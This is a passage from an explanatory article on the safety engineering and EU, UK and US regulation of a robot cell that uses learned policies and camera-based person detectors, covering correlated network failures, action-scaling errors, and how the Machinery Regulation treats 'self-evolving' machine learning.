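where $v_{\max}$ is the highest relative speed of person and robot, $T_{\text{stop}}$ the response time of the electronics, and $d_{\text{offset}}$ for instance 1.5 times the braking distance. With the speeds and braking distance of the bracket cell and a response time of 58 milliseconds, this gives 0.38 metres. The formula from ISO 10218 gives 0.98 metres for the same response time, including 0.20 metres of allowances. Most of the remaining gap arises because the worker keeps walking for the 0.3 seconds that the arm needs to brake. Both computers would calculate the same distance and stop the arm too late.

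The networks can likewise make the same mistake. If both computers run the same weights on the same image, both will fail to detect the same worker. Huang and colleagues describe the two halves as symmetric and do not call for differently trained networks.

Different training would help less than one might expect. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a network misses the person in scene $x$, and suppose that two separately trained networks have the same $q(x)$ and err independently within each scene. Averaged over all scenes, the probability that both miss is

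$$\Pr(\text{both miss})=\mathbb{E}\left[q(x)^2\right]=\left(\mathbb{E}[q(x)]\right)^2+\operatorname{Var}(q(x))$$

Suppose glare occurs in 1% of approaches. Two networks each miss half of the workers in glare and one in a thousand otherwise, or about 0.6% overall. If their errors are independent within each lighting condition, both miss the same worker in about one approach in 400, because glare raises both error rates at once. If their errors were independent across all approaches, this would happen in about one approach in 28,000. If new lamps cause glare all the time, it happens in one approach in four.

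In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs that different people had written from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Networks trained on the same images have at least as much in common as those programs did. A second sensor that works on a different physical principle, such as a pressure-sensitive mat in front of the tray, would protect against glare better than a second network, because light doesn't affect the mat.

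### Unchanged weights, different movements

A developer might expect a network to remain the same component as long as its weights do not change. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, shows that this is wrong for many VLAs. Such a policy outputs scaled numbers, and a separate file determines which physical movements they stand for. For each direction of movement, the conversion is

$$a=q_{01}+z\,(q_{99}-q_{01})$$

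where $z$ is the network's output and $q_{01}$ and $q_{99}$ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in a dataset. Suppose the correct file for the bracket cell has a sideways range of −2 to 2 centimetres per step. An output of 0.5 then means no movement. If somebody loads a file with a range of −1 to 3 centimetres, the same output moves the gripper 1 centimetre to the side at every step.

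Tai tested this on LIBERO by replaying recorded demonstrations in the simulator. He kept only the demonstrations that succeeded with the correct file, then replayed them with files from related datasets, which a developer could plausibly mistake for the correct one. The ranges in the table cover the results across these wrong files.

| Suite | Successes with the correct file | Successes with a wrong file |
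|---|---|---|
| Goal | 28 of 28 | 2 to 8 |
| Spatial | 26 of 26 | 0 to 4 |
| Object | 28 of 28 | 0 |
| Long | 23 of 23 | 0 or 1 |

In the worst case, even values a quarter of the way from the correct file to a wrong one reduced successes in the Goal suite from 28 to 17. No network ran during these replays, so the results don't show how a policy with live camera images would perform. It might correct some of the drift, or it might reach unfamiliar states and do worse.

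The team can calculate the size of the error before the robot moves, since it depends only on the two files and a set of typical outputs. But the size of the error is a poor basis for a tolerance, because even the wrong file with the smallest average error in the Spatial suite left only 3 successes out of 26. A safe rule is to accept only the file that the team tested.

In the bracket cell, the conventional limits on speed and space would still protect the worker from a policy with the wrong scaling, but a learned safety function has no such backup. For example, raising a detector's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 makes it miss more people, even though its weights stay the same.

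Tai recommends giving the scaling data a version number and a cryptographic hash (a tamper-resistant checksum), and checking both before operation. For a learned safety function, the same control should cover everything from the camera to the brake: camera settings, image cropping, weights, thresholds, scaling and software versions. The safety controller can keep the arm from starting if any hash differs from that of the tested configuration. After an intended change, the team has to repeat the earlier tests, which is called regression testing. IEC adds requirements for it in the new edition of Part 3.

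Replacing a lamp does not change any hash, so the owner also needs a maintenance rule requiring approval from the person responsible for the safety case before anyone changes the lighting, trays or camera mounts.

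## What does the law require before such a machine is sold?

In the European Union, the bracket cell needs a CE marking before anyone sells it or puts it to use. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation sets the rules for that marking, replacing a directive from 2006. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) gives 14 January, but the EU soon corrected the date.

The manufacturer has these duties, and a company that builds a machine for its own use counts as a manufacturer. An owner who assembles a robot cell in-house therefore has the same duties as an integrator who sells one. A cell that lacks only the software for its application counts as a machine, so a supplier can't avoid the duties by delivering the cell first and the policy later.

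### When an outside body has to take part

The assessment procedure depends on whether the machine or component is listed in Annex I of the regulation.

| Category | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Not listed | The manufacturer alone |
| Part B, for example light curtains and safety controllers | The manufacturer alone if it follows harmonised standards that cover all relevant requirements, otherwise with a notified body |
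| Part A | Always with a notified body |

Harmonised standards are European standards written at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, the law presumes that a machine built to it meets the requirements the standard covers.

A manufacturer that needs a notified body can choose between three procedures. The body can examine one specimen, after which the manufacturer ensures that later units match it. The body can instead approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system, or examine one individual machine, which suits a one-off cell. In each case the body's identification number follows the CE marking, so a buyer can see whether an outside body took part.

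Two of the six entries in Part A concern machine learning. Point 5 covers components that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Point 6 uses the same words for systems embedded in a machine, and the notified body assesses only those systems, not the whole machine. Which point applies depends on how the system reaches the market. A person detector that a sensor company sells separately comes under point 5, while one that the integrator trains and builds into the cell comes under point 6.

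Both entries apply only if the system performs a safety function. A policy behind a light curtain and a guarded press does not perform one, so neither entry covers it, even if it keeps learning during production.

### Requirements for behaviour that changes

Annex III contains the essential health and safety requirements, which every machine has to meet whoever assesses it. Several of them deal with self-evolving behaviour:

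- The risk assessment has to include hazards from any intended evolution of the behaviour that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale.
- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.
- Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.
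- Where relevant, the machine must tell operators in an understandable way what it is going to do and why.

The limit on task and movement space applies even if the learned part has no safety function. In the bracket cell, the conventional limit on the arm's space covers movement. Limiting the task takes more thought if the policy is a VLA, which may act on any instruction it receives. The integrator could lock the instruction to "take a bracket" during production. Telling operators why the arm is about to move is harder, because a diffusion policy produces a movement but no explanation for it.

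Other requirements apply to all control systems and restrict learning more severely. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, explicitly including during any learning phase. A person detector that adjusted its own weights during production would therefore be lawful only if the manufacturer could show that no adjustment would make it miss people, which would be even harder than showing that a fixed detector is reliable enough. The machine must also keep a log of interventions and of new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload.

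The regulation also covers dropped brackets, requiring manufacturers to pay particular attention that no piece held by the machine falls or flies out. But a requirement applies only where its hazard exists, so a policy that drops brackets behind a solid screen could still comply. None of these requirements sets a minimum success rate for a policy or a maximum miss rate for a detector.

### Does a frozen network evolve?

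Most networks in machines stop learning before delivery, and their weights stay fixed until somebody installs a new version. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", but Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that these frozen networks count as self-evolving. It reads the regulation as covering what a system can do, regardless of when the system learned to do it. A frozen network responds to situations its developers never programmed, and its behaviour comes from parameters that were adjusted automatically. Intertek concludes that the risk comes from learned behaviour, whether or not the learning continues after delivery.

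In *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), the law firm Gowling WLG likewise expects certification by a notified body to be mandatory for any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions. The firm doesn't discuss frozen networks, and it describes the accompanying safety requirements as limits that must hold while the system "adapts and learns", which fits a network that changes during operation better than a frozen one.

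The wording of the regulation gives considerable support to the contrary reading. If every trained network were self-evolving, the entries' words about evolution would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches". The risk assessment also has to cover an "intended evolution" that is foreseeable when the machine reaches the market, which suggests that the evolution comes later. A frozen detector has no such evolution, because it always gives the same output for the same image.

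The purpose of Part A weighs against the narrow reading. A category with a serious potential risk belongs there if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Both are true of a frozen person detector. The narrow reading would also leave the two entries with very little to cover, because the ban on hazardous changes already discourages manufacturers from selling safety functions that keep learning.

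Intertek relies on this kind of reasoning about risk and on unnamed expert interpretations, and doesn't address the phrase "intended evolution". It also sells assurance services for AI, so it would benefit if more systems needed assessment. Neither point makes its reading wrong. The narrow reading seems somewhat stronger on the text alone, but a manufacturer that follows it may have to withdraw a product if authorities disagree.

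The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act. They concern a different law, so they would not by themselves settle what "self-evolving" means in the Machinery Regulation. Commission guidance on the Machinery Regulation itself would influence authorities and notified bodies, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation.

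### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places extra duties on high-risk AI in areas including risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The EU originally planned to apply these duties directly to AI safety components in machinery from 2 August 2027.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that plan. The Official Journal published it on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later. It moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. High-risk AI in Section A products has to meet the act's requirements directly, while only a few of the act's articles apply to Section B products, including the one that defines high-risk systems.

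The Commission must now add the missing safeguards to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a legal act it adopts under powers given to it by the European Parliament and the Council. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, along with its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission has to finish well before then because Parliament and the Council each have two months to object, and either can extend that period by another two.

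In the meantime, a manufacturer can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that meets them is presumed to conform to the Machinery Regulation's requirements for such systems, until standards under the Machinery Regulation replace them. This helps only once the AI Act standards exist, and the EU cites delays in preparing them as one reason for the omnibus.

Some legal commentary is out of date. An article on robots and other physical AI on the legal website Mondaq, written after September 2026, still gives August 2027 as the date when the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to machinery, and describes the omnibus as a proposal. A manufacturer who relied on it would prepare for the wrong law and the wrong date.

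### One set of rules or two

The case for the change is that two laws would otherwise regulate the same detector. The Machinery Regulation requires data on safety-related decisions to be kept for a year, and the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. A manufacturer subject to both would have to work out whether one record satisfies both laws, and do the same for risk management, documentation and cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, companies and industry groups complained that such overlaps duplicate compliance work. Putting all the requirements into Annex III would let the manufacturer prove compliance once, under a law written for machines.

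The European Trade Union Confederation objects that the change removes binding protection before a replacement exists. Its article on the website Social Europe describes a forklift with AI-supported emergency braking that fails to recognise a colleague. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the network was at fault. The confederation wants every relevant safeguard from the AI Act to be transferred in full and asks for a clear timetable. It also points out that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

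The confederation warns of a two-year gap, but the omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for all other products to 2 August 2028. Machinery therefore loses a year compared with the original plan, but no time compared with products that stayed in Section A. If the Commission misses its deadline, however, the AI Act's duties will apply automatically to the other products, while machinery will have no equivalent until the delegated act is ready. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped, which will be accurate only once the delegated act applies.

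The forklift example also depends on the dispute about frozen networks. The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving machinery to record data on its decisions. This duty would already cover the braking system on Intertek's reading, but on the narrow reading a frozen braking network would be exempt, and the confederation's complaint would be justified.

The omnibus lets the Commission switch off individual AI Act duties for products in Section A where another law already gives equal protection. Keeping machinery in Section A could therefore have resolved the overlap less drastically. Manufacturers would have had less certainty until the Commission decided which duties to switch off, but workers would still have been protected by the remaining ones.

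The confederation also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems like the forklift's brakes. The final text makes that unlikely. It excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or efficiency where safety is not involved, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, which clearly covers a braking system that has to recognise people.

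Qualifying as a safety component makes a system high-risk only if the product also requires third-party conformity assessment. The meaning of "self-evolving" can therefore determine both whether a notified body takes part and whether the system is high-risk. If a frozen detector built into a machine needs no notified body, it would apparently not be high-risk, and the safeguards due in 2028 would not apply to it.

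### The bracket cell with conventional safeguards

Suppose the owner builds the cell with a light curtain, a safety controller and a closed guard around the press, and the policy only moves brackets. The arm arrives as partly completed machinery, with a declaration of incorporation instead of a CE marking. The light curtain and the safety controller are Part B products, and their manufacturers have already assessed them.

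Part B lists presses for cold metalworking if a person loads or unloads them by hand and their moving parts can travel more than 6 millimetres at over 30 millimetres per second. In the bracket cell, the arm loads the press, so the entry should not apply as long as nobody removes the finished parts by hand.

If no entry applies, the owner can assess the cell without a third party. The owner carries out the risk assessment, compiles the technical documentation, signs the declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. The risk assessment has to cover what the policy might do within the arm's limits, but not how many brackets it seats.

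Without the guard on the press, the owner would have to rely on the policy to protect the worker from fragments. The regulation makes this difficult even before a notified body is involved, because manufacturers must first eliminate hazards or reduce risks through the design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. An accurate policy is therefore a weak reason to leave out a guard that would contain the fragments.

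Retraining the policy later is a digital modification of the machine. It counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain additional protective measures, such as guards that affect the existing safety control system. Anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to reassess the affected machine. An integrator can reduce uncertainty about whether retraining is substantial by planning for it in the original risk assessment and setting the conventional limits so that they protect people whatever the new policy does. The Mondaq article on physical AI similarly recommends a separate safety layer that the AI cannot override and written criteria for deciding when a software change is substantial.

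### The bracket cell with a learned person detector

If the owner replaces the light curtain with a camera and a frozen network, the procedure depends on both who supplies the network and what "self-evolving" means.

| Person detector | If frozen networks count as self-evolving | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately | Notified body required (Part A) | Notified body required unless harmonised standards cover the device fully (Part B) |
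| Built into a new cell | Notified body required, for the detector only (Part A) | Manufacturer alone, if nothing else in the cell is listed |
| Continues to learn in use | Notified body required (Part A) | Notified body required (Part A) |

The dispute may make little practical difference for a detector sold separately. Part B lists protective devices that detect people, and their manufacturers can assess conformity without a notified body only if harmonised standards specific to that category cover all relevant requirements. The existing standards for camera-based devices were written for simpler methods. Unless a harmonised standard for learned detectors appears in time, the manufacturer will need a notified body under either reading.

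The dispute matters most for a detector that the integrator builds into the cell. Under the narrow reading, a sensor company with long experience of protective devices would need a notified body, but an integrator could approve the first detector it ever trained without one. This odd result is a good practical argument for Intertek's reading, though a court might say that lawmakers should close the gap. Until somebody settles the question, an integrator would be wise to involve a notified body voluntarily, or to keep the light curtain and use the detector only to slow the arm.

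A notified body's experts would have to judge the detector's training data, tests and operating conditions without an agreed method for learned safety functions, because the planned specification for them is still missing. Two notified bodies could therefore ask for different evidence.

Replacing the lamps on the ceiling of the hall doesn't seem to be a modification of the machine, let alone a substantial one, because the lamps are not part of it. But the regulation defines intended use by the manufacturer's instructions. If these list three lamp settings and the owner installs a fourth, the owner is using the detector outside its intended use, although the CE marking is still on the cell. Manufacturers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and people often replace lamps. A clear warning in the instructions might not be enough if a light sensor could stop the arm when the illuminance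 leaves the tested range.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK government responded to a consultation on machinery law on 25 February 2026. According to Gowling WLG, the government intends to apply the EU regulation in Northern Ireland, as the Windsor Framework on trade there requires. Great Britain will continue to accept machines with a CE marking, so a bracket cell that meets the EU rules can be sold there without a second assessment. The government also plans to add similar measures to its 2008 machinery regulations. Gowling WLG expects mandatory outside assessment for some machine learning in safety functions, but the exact scope depends on future legislation. If Britain copies the words "self-evolving behaviour", the dispute over them will arise there too.

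US federal workplace law has no equivalent to the CE marking and generally doesn't require approval before an industrial robot is sold. It mainly regulates employers. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires them to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury, and federal rules require guards on dangerous machines. Presses have their own additional rules, but the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no specific standard for robots.

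Consensus standards fill much of that gap. The American robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, is the national version of ISO 10218 and is voluntary unless a contract or a local rule requires it. However, OSHA can use an industry standard as evidence that a hazard is recognised and that a remedy exists, so an American owner of the bracket cell would probably install the same light curtain as a European owner. If the American owner replaced the curtain with a learned detector, federal law would not generally require an outside body to examine the network first. The owner, as the employer, would have to judge whether the detector still protected the worker after the lamps changed, and might have to defend that judgement to an inspector or a court after an accident.
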